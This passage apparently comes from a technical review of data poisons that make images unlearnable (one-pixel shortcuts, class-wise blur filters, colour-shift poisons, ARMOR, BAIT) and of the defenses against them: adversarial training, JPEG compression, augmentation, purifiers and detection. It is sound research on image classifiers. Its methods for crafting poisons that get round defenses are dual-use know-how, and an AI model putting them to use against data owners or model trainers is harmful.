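| Hypocritical, robust crafting model | 75.22 | 86.56 | 8/255 |
| Error-maximizing, hybrid | 4.16 | 82.74 | 4/255 |
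| EntF, hybrid | 12.93 | 76.55 | 4/255 |

Making the noise also work against standard training weakens it slightly against adversarial training. At a training radius of 8/255, the hybrid noise reduced accuracy to 74.30%, compared with 71.57% for EntF-push. Averaging the noise from a standard and a robust crafting model was much less effective, with accuracy still at 82.30% at the best radius.

Against the hybrid, even the best of these options gives accuracy 18 points below that of standard training on clean data. About four of those points come from adversarial training at 4/255, which would lower accuracy on clean data too. The other 14 or so come from the poison, and the trainer would need to know which radius to choose to keep the drop that small.

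## Perturbations the norm ball does not cover

Unlike EntF, which keeps every clean image inside the trainer's ball, other poisons put the clean image far outside it. Adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ radius covers only changes that move each color value by at most that radius, but many larger changes leave a picture easy to recognize. At a training radius of 8/255, one such poison reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%, whereas EntF left it above 70%.

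### The MNIST-CIFAR experiment

The simplest example is MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset of digits stacked on photographs. Harshay Shah and colleagues built it in 2020 to study networks' tendency to learn simple patterns. One class pairs a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck. Tao and colleagues treat the digit as if a poisoner had added it to the photograph. Randomizing the digits in the test images shows whether a network has learned to classify the photographs, because only the photograph then predicts the class.

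The table gives the range of accuracies for three networks.

| Training | Original test images | Digits randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9–100 | 48.8–49.1 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.3 for the whole image | 99.9–100 | 49.2–51.6 |
| Adversarial, digit free to change, photograph fixed | 89.7–91.5 | 88.6–91.2 |

The radius of 0.3 in the second row is almost ten times the usual one. Because the ball is uniform, it allows perturbations this large in both halves of the image. They leave the digit legible but can ruin much of the photograph, which is the half the trainer wants the network to learn from.

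For the last row, with $x_m$ for the digit and $x_c$ for the photograph, Tao and colleagues allowed every $x'$ that satisfies

$$\|x_m-x'_m\|_\infty+\infty\cdot\|x_c-x'_c\|_\infty\le 1.$$

The infinite weight keeps the photograph fixed. The networks' accuracy on the original test images then fell by about nine points, but randomizing the digits lowered it almost no further because the networks had stopped using them.

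### One-pixel shortcuts

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, showed that a much smaller mark can do the same job. Their poison sets one pixel to a fixed color in every image of a class, with a different position and color for each class. Each of the three color channels takes its lowest or highest value, so there are eight possible colors and, on CIFAR-10, 8,192 combinations of position and color. For each class, the poisoner picks the position $p$ and color $\xi$ with the highest value of

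$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sum_j|x_j(p)-\xi_j|\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_x\big[\sum_j|x_j(p)-\xi_j|\big]},$$

where $x$ runs over the clean images of the class and $j$ over the color channels. The numerator favors pixels that change a lot, and the denominator favors pixels that change by a similar amount in every image.

The search takes about 30 seconds and needs no crafting model. The pixels it found reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.01% to 15.56% under standard training, while a random pixel and color for each class reduced it to only 50.67% on average. The position matters more than the color. Accuracy was 46.22% when the position stayed fixed within a class and the color varied, and 85.34% when the color stayed fixed and the position varied.

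Wu and colleagues then tried adversarial training with balls in two norms.

| Adversarial training | Clean data | One-pixel shortcut | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 82.72 | 11.08 | 83.02 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | 87.68 | 43.26 | 71.00 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 1 | 82.58 | 50.29 | 81.75 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 2 | 73.45 | 73.70 | 74.51 |

The usual $\ell_\infty$ training removed all the harm from EM noise but left the one-pixel model 72 points below the clean AT baseline, which is worse than standard training on the same poison. The shrinkage rule from the Gaussian example suggests that when a shortcut is too large for the ball, adversarial training weakens genuine features proportionally more than it weakens the shortcut. Suppose a genuine feature has a mean of 0.05 and the mark has a mean of 0.5, on the scale where color values run from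 0 to 1. Standard training gives the mark ten times the weight of the genuine feature. At a training radius of 8/255 the ratio rises to 25, and at 16/255 the classifier drops the genuine feature altogether.

The $\ell_2$ results fit the 2021 bound closely. A one-pixel change alters three color values by at most 1 each, so its $\ell_2$ norm is at most $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. (Ordinary noise that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has almost the same norm, 1.74.) A ball of radius 2 around the poisoned image therefore always contains the clean image, and at that radius the poison had no measurable effect. But training with this ball lowers accuracy by 20 points even on clean data. An $\ell_\infty$ ball that always covered the changed pixel would need a radius of 1, which would allow every possible image.

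Data augmentation worked better. Cutout raised accuracy to 61.68%, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image transformations, raised it to 71.18%. Together they raised it to 79.70% without adversarial training. Adding $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training to RandAugment reduced accuracy from 71.18% to 44.86%, a much larger drop than the nine points it caused on clean data.

A trainer who knows about the pixel can therefore avoid most of the harm, but the poisoner can exploit the weaknesses of several defenses at once. Wu and colleagues put EM noise and the one-pixel mark on the same images. Adversarial training counters the noise and augmentation counters the pixel, yet the best of the nine training methods they tried, adversarial training with RandAugment, reached only 46.23% accuracy. Changing more pixels also makes the mark harder to remove. With two pixels per image, accuracy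 under RandAugment alone fell to 46.45%, though the marks are easier to see.

### Class-wise convolution filters

A poisoner can also alter the whole picture by a large amount. *CUDA* ("convolution-based unlearnable dataset"; Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs every image with a filter that depends on its class. For CIFAR-10, each filter is a 3 by 3 grid of weights, with a 1 in a random position and random numbers between 0 and 0.3 elsewhere. Each new color value is the weighted sum of the old values around it, and the poisoner then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1.

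The procedure takes 11 seconds for CIFAR-10 and needs no model to craft the poison. The data owner keeps the random seed secret and deletes the original images. The filter mixes neighboring pixel values, so it changes the image most along edges, where those values differ most. No norm bound limits the size of the change.

The blur itself does little harm. When Sadasivan and colleagues used one filter for all classes, standard training on CIFAR-10 still reached 90.47% accuracy. With a separate filter for each class, accuracy fell to 18.48%. This network had learned to recognize the filters, since it classified 99.91% of test images correctly when they were blurred with the filters of their own classes, but only 2.53% when the filters were swapped between classes.

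A theorem for a simple case helps explain this. In the clean data, the two classes $y=\pm1$ follow normal distributions $\mathcal N(y\mu,I)$. Blurring multiplies each input by a matrix $A_y$ that depends on the class, which turns the distributions into $\mathcal N(yA_y\mu,A_y^2)$. The clean classes differ only in their means, so the best classifier is linear. The blurred classes also differ in how neighboring numbers vary together, so the best classifier for them is quadratic and uses this difference, which clean data lack. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that for any nonzero $\mu$ and any allowed filter on one class, some filter on the other makes the quadratic classifier less accurate on clean data. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial training.

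Their experiments do. They follow the training settings of the REM paper and take their clean AT baselines at 4/255 from it.

| Dataset | Standard training on the poison | Adversarial training on the poison, 4/255 | Clean AT baseline, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18.48 | 44.40 | 89.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.69 | 34.34 | 64.50 |
| ImageNet-100 | 8.96 | 38.68 | 66.62 |

Unlike with the one-pixel mark, adversarial training helps with the blurred images, but it still leaves CIFAR-10 accuracy 45 points below the baseline. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the radius grew, to 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. With REM noise, by contrast, Sadasivan and colleagues measured a rise from 48.16% at 4/255 to 78.71% at 8/255. Of the six norm balls tried on the blurred images, an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 gave the highest accuracy, 51.19%.

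The poison also transfers well. DenseNet-121, which resisted REM, reached 45.95% accuracy on the blurred images, against 83.27% on clean ones.

Clean data are still a good remedy. With 80% of CIFAR-10 blurred, adversarial training at 4/255 gave 84.34% accuracy, five points below the baseline. Training on the clean fifth alone gave 79.41%, so including the blurred images improved accuracy.

### Combined spatial and color changes

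Shifting the colors of a whole picture is another large change that people tolerate. DUNE (Wang et al., 2026, *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*) combines such a shift with noise that resembles TAP and stays within 8/255.

The color part adds one constant to all the red values of an image, another to the green and a third to the blue. Every image in a class gets the same three constants, so ten classes need thirty numbers. The poisoner looks for constants that make crafting models misclassify the images. The search method, particle swarm optimization, moves a set of candidate solutions toward the best ones found so far, without using gradients. A penalty discourages visible changes. One of its terms takes effect when the typical change reaches about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual poison radius, though two other similarity measures may keep the shifts smaller. Both parts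 of the attack use five snapshots from the training of one ResNet-18 as crafting models.

The paper's headline figure for ResNet-18, 23.29%, is an average over seven defenses and undefended training. Under adversarial training alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 24.96% for ResNet-18 and 21.72% for VGG-19. On ImageNet-100 it was 15.00%.

Removing parts of the method shows which ones produce the resistance. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under adversarial training, with all five snapshots in use.

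| Poison | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 77.50 | 66.92 |
| Color shift only | 28.96 | 22.06 |
| Both | 24.41 | 20.59 |

The color shift, which is defined by thirty numbers, causes nearly all of this poison's damage. Adversarial training removes most of the effect of the noise, as it does with TAP, but leaves the color shift in place.

These figures are hard to judge without the training radius and a clean AT baseline, but the paper's results for older poisons strongly hint at the radius. The table compares those results with the figures from the papers on one-pixel shortcuts and convolution filters.

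| Poison | Adversarial training in the DUNE paper | $\ell_2$ radius 0.5, earlier papers | $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 69.72 | 71.00 | 83.02 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 40.28 | 43.26 | 11.08 |
| Convolution filters | 49.32 | 51.19 | 32.85 |

All three figures are within about three points of the $\ell_2$ column and far from the other column. The DUNE paper relies on the code of Tao and colleagues, whose main CIFAR-10 experiments used an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. The DUNE tests therefore probably used that ball too. This would also explain the unusually low figure for EM noise and the apparent improvement on one-pixel shortcuts since 2022.

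If so, the right baseline is probably close to the 87.68% that Wu and colleagues measured on clean data, and DUNE lowers accuracy by about 63 points. But the test was easy for the poisoner, because an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 covers a uniform shift of only about 2 steps in each color value. The results are little evidence of how DUNE would fare against an $\ell_\infty$ ball of 8/255 or larger.

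The same caution applies to semantic deep hiding, a 2024 method by Meng and colleagues that hides other image content inside the training pictures. In tests by Wang and colleagues, adversarial training on images poisoned this way gave 49.37% accuracy with ResNet-18 and 45.41% with VGG-19, up from about 10% without a defense. The ResNet-18 result would be roughly 38 points below the same borrowed baseline.

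### Defenses fitted to the transformation

A trainer would naturally respond by searching over the kind of change the poisoner made, as in the MNIST-CIFAR experiment. The 2021 bound still holds if the search can reach the clean image from the poisoned one.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested a variant of adversarial training against their own poison. It looks for filters, one per class, that maximize the loss when applied to the blurred images. With filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels across, it reached 39.05%, 46.21% and 38.48% accuracy, no real improvement on ordinary adversarial training. They explain that nobody can invert the blur without the secret filters or the clean images. But the bound only requires the trainer to search a set that contains the inverse of the poisoner's filter, not to know the filter itself. The inverse of a 3 by 3 filter is usually much larger than the original, and they also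 restricted the weights, so their search may have been unable to recover the clean images.

A random transformation did better than this worst-case search. *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed COIN, which slightly scrambles each image before training. For every pixel, COIN draws random horizontal and vertical offsets of up to two pixels and replaces the pixel with a blend of the four pixels nearest the new location. Images of the same class no longer share the same blur, so the filter no longer reliably indicates the label. The table gives accuracy after training on the convolution poison, averaged over four networks.

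| Dataset | No defense | Adversarial training | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.92 | 47.04 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.42 | 33.85 | 47.41 |
| ImageNet-20 (64 by 64 pixels) | 37.5 | 52.5 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet-100 (224 by 224 pixels) | 22.60 | 36.60 | 37.48 |

COIN recovers about 47 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 but barely beats adversarial training on ImageNet-100. Its two-pixel offsets may be too small for ImageNet-100's larger images, where the poison uses filters nine pixels across. Li and colleagues designed two new poisons, one with purely horizontal filters and one with purely vertical filters, and COIN raised average accuracy on both from about 41% to 72% or 73%.

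The paper gives no result for COIN on clean images, so it is unclear how much the scrambling itself lowers accuracy. That effect can't explain the whole remaining gap, because COIN reached 80.1% on one-pixel shortcuts. COIN presumably works on those shortcuts by moving the marked pixel around and blending it with its neighbors.

The trainer has to recognize the blur to decide when to use COIN. Li and colleagues noticed that the blurred images have darker borders, probably because the filter treats everything beyond the edge as black. They sum each of the three color channels along each of the four borders and feed the twelve sums to a linear classifier. It distinguished convolution poisons from other poisons with 88% to 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and over 99% on ImageNet-20. A poisoner who knew about the detector could probably avoid the dark borders by extending the image before blurring it.

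COIN helps against only some poisons. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, it again raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the convolution poison to 72%, but left accuracy at 19% on both EM noise and DUNE. COIN moves pixels, which does not change a uniform color shift.

A simple preprocessing step weakens DUNE. Rescaling each color channel of each image to a standard mean and spread largely cancels a constant shift, even if the trainer doesn't know the shift's size. When Wang and colleagues added this rescaling to JPEG compression, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 28.88% to 67.97%. They present the result as evidence of DUNE's robustness because the same treatment gave about 80% on older poisons, but the trainer still gains 39 points from rescaling.

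Adversarial training might do better still if it searched over color shifts as well as noise within 8/255. This would add only three numbers per image to the search, and a wide enough range would include the clean original. Wang and colleagues combined adversarial training with random color shifts and saw only a limited improvement. But random shifts aren't chosen to maximize the loss, so this result doesn't settle how well a worst-case search would work.

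### Targeted poisons and backdoors

Backdoor triggers often lie outside the ball because, like the one-pixel mark, a small printed pattern changes a few color values by nearly their full range. Tao and colleagues cite early experiments suggesting that adversarial training can even make such attacks stronger, by Cheng-Hsin Weng, Yan-Ting Lee and Shan-Hung Wu, who described a trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness in 2020. The one-pixel results suggest a possible mechanism, since adversarial training there made the network rely more on a conspicuous mark and less on the weaker features of real images. The 2021 bound would not protect against backdoors even if the trigger were inside the ball. It limits the loss on clean inputs, where a backdoored model is supposed to work normally, and it assumes correct labels, which many backdoor attacks change.

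The bound limits only the average loss, so a targeted poison can succeed while keeping every label correct and every change within the radius. If a poison makes a model misclassify one chosen image out of 10,000, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. Adversarial training might still defeat a particular targeted poison, but high natural accuracy afterwards would not be evidence that it had.

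## The cost of adversarial training and cheaper defenses

Even when adversarial training removes a poison's effect completely, it takes several times as much computation as standard training and produces a model that is less accurate on clean images. Defenses that need less computation have appeared since 2021, and some work better than adversarial training against the poisons designed to defeat it.

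### What the trainer pays

A standard training step runs a batch of images through one forward and backward pass of the network to compute a gradient. PGD adds another forward and backward pass for each step of its search, so a training step takes 8 passes with 7-step PGD and 11 with 10-step PGD. The computation increases by somewhat less than 8 or 11 times, because the search doesn't need the gradients of the weights.

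Adversarial training lowers accuracy more on some datasets than on others. In the 2021 tests by Tao and colleagues, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by 9.4 points. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the same drop in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*. In their tests on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, accuracy fell from 77.61% to 59.65%.

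The trainer must also choose a training radius without knowing the poison's radius. On CIFAR-10, the best training radius ranged from 4/255 against EntF to 14/255 against hypocritical noise.

No fixed training radius protects against every poison. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) prove this for datasets that noise of radius $\varepsilon$ can make linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can label every image correctly. For any training radius $\varepsilon_a$, some poison of radius $\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon$ keeps such a dataset linearly separable even when each poisoned image is perturbed by up to $\varepsilon_a$. On CIFAR-10, adding one random pattern of radius 8/255 per class let a linear classifier label 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. A poison of radius 16/255 can therefore leave a usable shortcut under adversarial training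 at 8/255. The theorem doesn't prove that a deep network will learn the shortcut, but networks tend to learn linear patterns early in training.

Liu and colleagues call the extra resources that adversarial training requires a practical victory for their linear poison, but they concede that a trainer will always find some way to learn from pictures that people can still recognize. A survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, recommends measuring how much extra data, computing and adaptation a trainer needs to get a usable model. By that measure, a poison's strength depends on the least demanding defense that works against it, which may not be adversarial training.

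### Compression and grayscale

In 2023, Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson proposed image shortcut squeezing, which simplifies the images before ordinary training. It uses JPEG compression or grayscale conversion, both of which take almost no computation. JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely than coarse detail, so it discards much of the poison's noise. Grayscale conversion replaces each pixel's three color values with one brightness value, which removes patterns that depend on color.

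The tests of the linear poison allow a direct comparison with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

| Poison | Grayscale | JPEG, quality 80 | JPEG, quality 20 | Adversarial training, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 80.6 |
| EM | 89.2 | 34.0 | 72.5 | 80.2 |
| TAP | 19.4 | 42.9 | 84.1 | 77.8 |
| REM | 69.4 | 79.9 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
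| SEP | 9.6 | 49.7 | 86.2 | 72.2 |
| Autoregressive | 38.4 | 69.4 | 86.7 | 71.7 |
| Synthetic patches | 82.8 | 31.7 | 54.0 | 79.8 |
| Linear | 17.0 | 37.0 | 67.9 | 79.3 |

REM limited accuracy to 43% under adversarial training at 4/255, but mild JPEG compression raised it to 80%. JPEG compression at quality 20 removed nearly all the effect of SEP and autoregressive noise, the two poisons that did the most harm under adversarial training at 8/255. Accuracy was 14 to 15 points higher than with adversarial training.

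JPEG was much less effective against the synthetic patches, probably because patches of uniform color are coarse detail. The linear poison also remained fairly effective: at quality 10, the strongest compression tested, accuracy on it reached 76.7%, compared with 83.4% for adversarial training at 4/255. The claim of a practical victory is therefore more convincing for this poison than for REM, although a trainer can still avoid the extra computation of adversarial training by accepting a loss of about seven points.

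Grayscale conversion completely removed the effect of EM noise but did almost nothing against SEP. A trainer who doesn't know which poison the data contains would have to try both treatments and compare the results.

### Augmentation and detection

UEraser, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the worst-case search from adversarial training to augmentations. It draws several random augmentations of each image, such as crops and color changes, and trains on the version with the highest loss. These transformations can change an image by far more than 8/255 without hiding what it shows.

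Zhu and colleagues first looked for a way to detect a poison. A linear model fits only 46.5% of the labels in clean CIFAR-10, but it fits 99.99% after EM noise and 78.5% after REM noise. A two-layer network separates clean from poisoned data better, fitting 57% of the clean labels and at least 97% of the labels for every poison in their main CIFAR-10 test. Their other test subtracts 0.5 from every color value of the training images, which ruins most of the content but leaves the poison's pattern readable. A network trained on the shifted images scored 49% on unshifted held-out images when the data was clean and at least 97% when it was poisoned. With a threshold of 70%, this test still flagged datasets in which only 60% of the images carried noise.

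The same researchers found that strong augmentations hide the difference. With random resized crops, color changes and grayscale, the two-layer network fitted about 27% of the labels whether the images were clean or carried REM noise. They based a defense on this finding. The trainer adversarially trains the small network on the poisoned data, then uses it to compute adversarial noise once for each image. The real network is trained on the images with this noise added, using the strong augmentations. Computing the noise on the small network is more than three times as fast as on a ResNet-18.

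The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the two poisons designed to beat adversarial training and for error-maximizing noise, along with the average over all eight poisons they tested.

| Defense | REM | EntF | Error-maximizing | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.30 | 83.10 | 7.19 | 23.0 |
| Adversarial training | 81.06 | 73.61 | 84.75 | 82.8 |
| Image shortcut squeezing | 83.84 | 77.02 | 84.36 | 81.6 |
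| UEraser | 78.39 | 87.40 | 47.46 | 78.5 |
| Strong augmentation | 79.21 | 90.84 | 56.96 | 76.0 |
| Strong augmentation with adversarial noise | 79.28 | 88.17 | 61.19 | 84.0 |

Adversarial training performs worst in the table against EntF, almost ten points below no defense. EntF noise from a robust crafting model does little harm to standard training, and augmentation removes most of that harm. Against REM, the defenses that need less compute come within three points of adversarial training or exceed it. Adversarial training clearly outperforms the augmentation methods only against error-maximizing noise, where compression works just as well.

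### Purification

A purifier is meant to remove the noise from the images before training. Yu and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a list of random numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A penalty limits how much information the numbers can carry.

They explain why this limit removes shortcuts in particular. Suppose that a feature's averages in two classes are $2\delta$ apart and that it varies within each class with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $r=\delta/\sigma$. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, the feature's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution satisfies

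$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2)-\ln 2\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln(1+r^2),$$

and it increases with $r$. The penalty keeps this divergence small, so it distorts features with a large $r$ the most. An effective shortcut has a large $r$, because it differs clearly between classes and varies little within each. A genuine feature with a large $r$ would suffer in the same way, but clean photographs apparently have few of these, or a linear model would fit them better.

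The method works in two stages. In the first, a tight limit keeps most of the noise out of the reconstruction. An extra decoder, given the image's label and compressed form, learns to predict what the reconstruction lacks, and the trainer subtracts this prediction from the image. The second stage repeats the process with a looser limit and keeps the final reconstruction. Both stages use only the poisoned data, but the trainer sets the limits according to how large such noise usually is, so purification also relies on a guess about the poison. Yu and colleagues report, however, that the exact settings matter little.

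AVATAR (Dolatabadi et al., 2023) instead purifies images with a diffusion model. It adds random noise to each image to drown out the poison, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The model must first learn from clean images what pictures normally look like. In the CIFAR-10 test, it was trained on clean CIFAR-10, and anyone with access to that dataset would not need the poisoned copy.

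The table compares these defenses on CIFAR-10. The averages over seven poisons, which include REM and SEP, are calculated from the published averages over eight. The one-pixel shortcut has its own column because adversarial training fails completely against it.

| Defense | Clean data | Average of seven poisons | Difference | One-pixel shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 85.17 | 84.0 | −1.2 | 9.48 |
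| UEraser | 92.27 | 65.2 | −27.1 | 64.02 |
| Grayscale | 92.74 | 41.0 | −51.8 | 19.43 |
| JPEG | 85.47 | 83.4 | −2.1 | 77.33 |
| Diffusion model | 89.61 | 86.5 | −3.1 | 71.62 |
| Variational autoencoder | 93.29 | 90.2 | −3.1 | 88.95 |

On the seven poisons, adversarial training falls least below its own clean baseline. The autoencoder is still six points more accurate because it hardly harms clean images. UEraser does much worse here than in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, and the partly different set of poisons may not fully explain the difference.

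On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's lowest accuracy was 86.38%, against REM. On CIFAR-100 data poisoned with REM, it reached 68.52%, compared with 59.34% for adversarial training. Its advantage grew when the noise was larger. For five poisons with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 16/255 or an $\ell_2$ radius of 4, the autoencoder averaged 87.63% and adversarial training 73.19%.

The results on a subset of ImageNet are less reliable, because the figures for adversarial training and compression on REM and on the synthetic patches match those for CIFAR-100 to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error. On EM noise, one of the two remaining poisons, the autoencoder reached 74.80% and adversarial training 56.74%.

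### Counter-moves and pretrained models

Poison designers have responded to augmentation much as REM's designers responded to adversarial training. In *ARMOR*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) first measured how much augmentation weakens existing poisons, using DeepAA, which automatically selects augmentations for a dataset. DeepAA raised a wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.38% to 66.14% under EM noise, and from 24.50% to 50.38% under REM noise. They claim to have been the first to discover this weakness, which is doubtful because UEraser and the strong augmentations above date from 2023.

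ARMOR includes the augmentation in the crafting of the noise. If $A$ is the simulated augmentation, the noise solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p}L\big(f_\theta(A(x_i+\delta_i)),y_i\big).$$

Because the poisoner doesn't know which augmentation the trainer will use, ARMOR picks the one for each class whose gradients best match those of the unaugmented images. It also gives the crafting model a module that relates distant parts of the image. Gong and colleagues report that on augmented data ARMOR lowers accuracy by up to 60% more than earlier poisons. They also describe it as robust to adversarial training. That would be surprising at a radius of 4/255 or more, because ARMOR's objective contains no adversarial perturbation, and REM did almost no harm at that radius when its crafting model was not adversarially trained.

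A trainer can also start from a model that someone else has trained on other images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 reached 61.82% accuracy with EM noise and 74.46% with REM, compared with 84.10% on clean data. A ResNet-50 reached 85.06% with REM, 1.4 points below its clean result. The clean figures are about ten points lower than training from scratch usually gives, so in this setup pretraining lowered accuracy about as much as adversarial training does.

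This is probably because a pretrained network already has features that describe the content of a picture, so linking them to the labels is no harder than learning the noise. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, accuracy on the poisoned data fell steadily.

Their counter-move, BAIT, uses noise that overrides the content. The poisoner trains a pretrained crafting model on images that carry the noise of their own class. They then adjust the noise so that adding class $j$'s pattern to an image of class $i$ makes the model answer $j$:

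$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb E\,L\big(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big),\qquad i\ne j,$$

where $\theta^*(\delta)$ are the weights after that training. At a radius of 8/255, this held four pretrained networks to between 14% and 22% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 they still reached 21% to 28%, far above the 1% that guessing would give.

### The trainer moves last

ARMOR and BAIT can protect only pictures that their owners have yet to release. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the owner fixes the noise at release and cannot optimize it again, while the other side can use countermeasures aimed at that particular protection. Write $\mathcal A_t$ for the training methods known at time $t$. The accuracy that a well-informed trainer can get from the released data $\hat D$ is then

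$$\max_{M\in\mathcal A_t}\ \mathrm{accuracy}\big(M(\hat D)\big).$$

This maximum can only rise over time, because old methods remain available as new ones appear. Pictures released with REM noise in 2022 withstood adversarial training at small radii, but the 2024 autoencoder recovers 86% accuracy from the same kind of data. An owner who needs a photograph to stay unusable for years therefore cannot rely on a test against the defenses that exist when it is released.

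A real trainer may still fall short of this maximum, because validation images held out from the poisoned data contain the noise too. In one test by Zhu and colleagues, a network trained on EM data scored 99.99% on poisoned validation images and 10.02% on clean ones. A trainer who saw only the first score would have no reason to try a defense.

A small clean test set would be enough to detect a model that is only guessing. With 100 correctly labeled clean photographs, a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Choosing between defenses that differ by two points would take thousands of photographs.

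The detection tests need no clean images from the same source, but they need a threshold that depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, a linear model fitted the labels of 31.7% of the clean images and only 40.3% of the images with REM noise, so a threshold of 70% would miss the poison, although the two-layer network detected it. The tests flag data that is suspiciously easy to fit, so they might well miss EntF, which makes the classes harder to separate.

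Some trainers will defeat a poison without knowing it was there. Pretrained models, augmentation and JPEG compression are all common, and each can remove much of a poison's effect.
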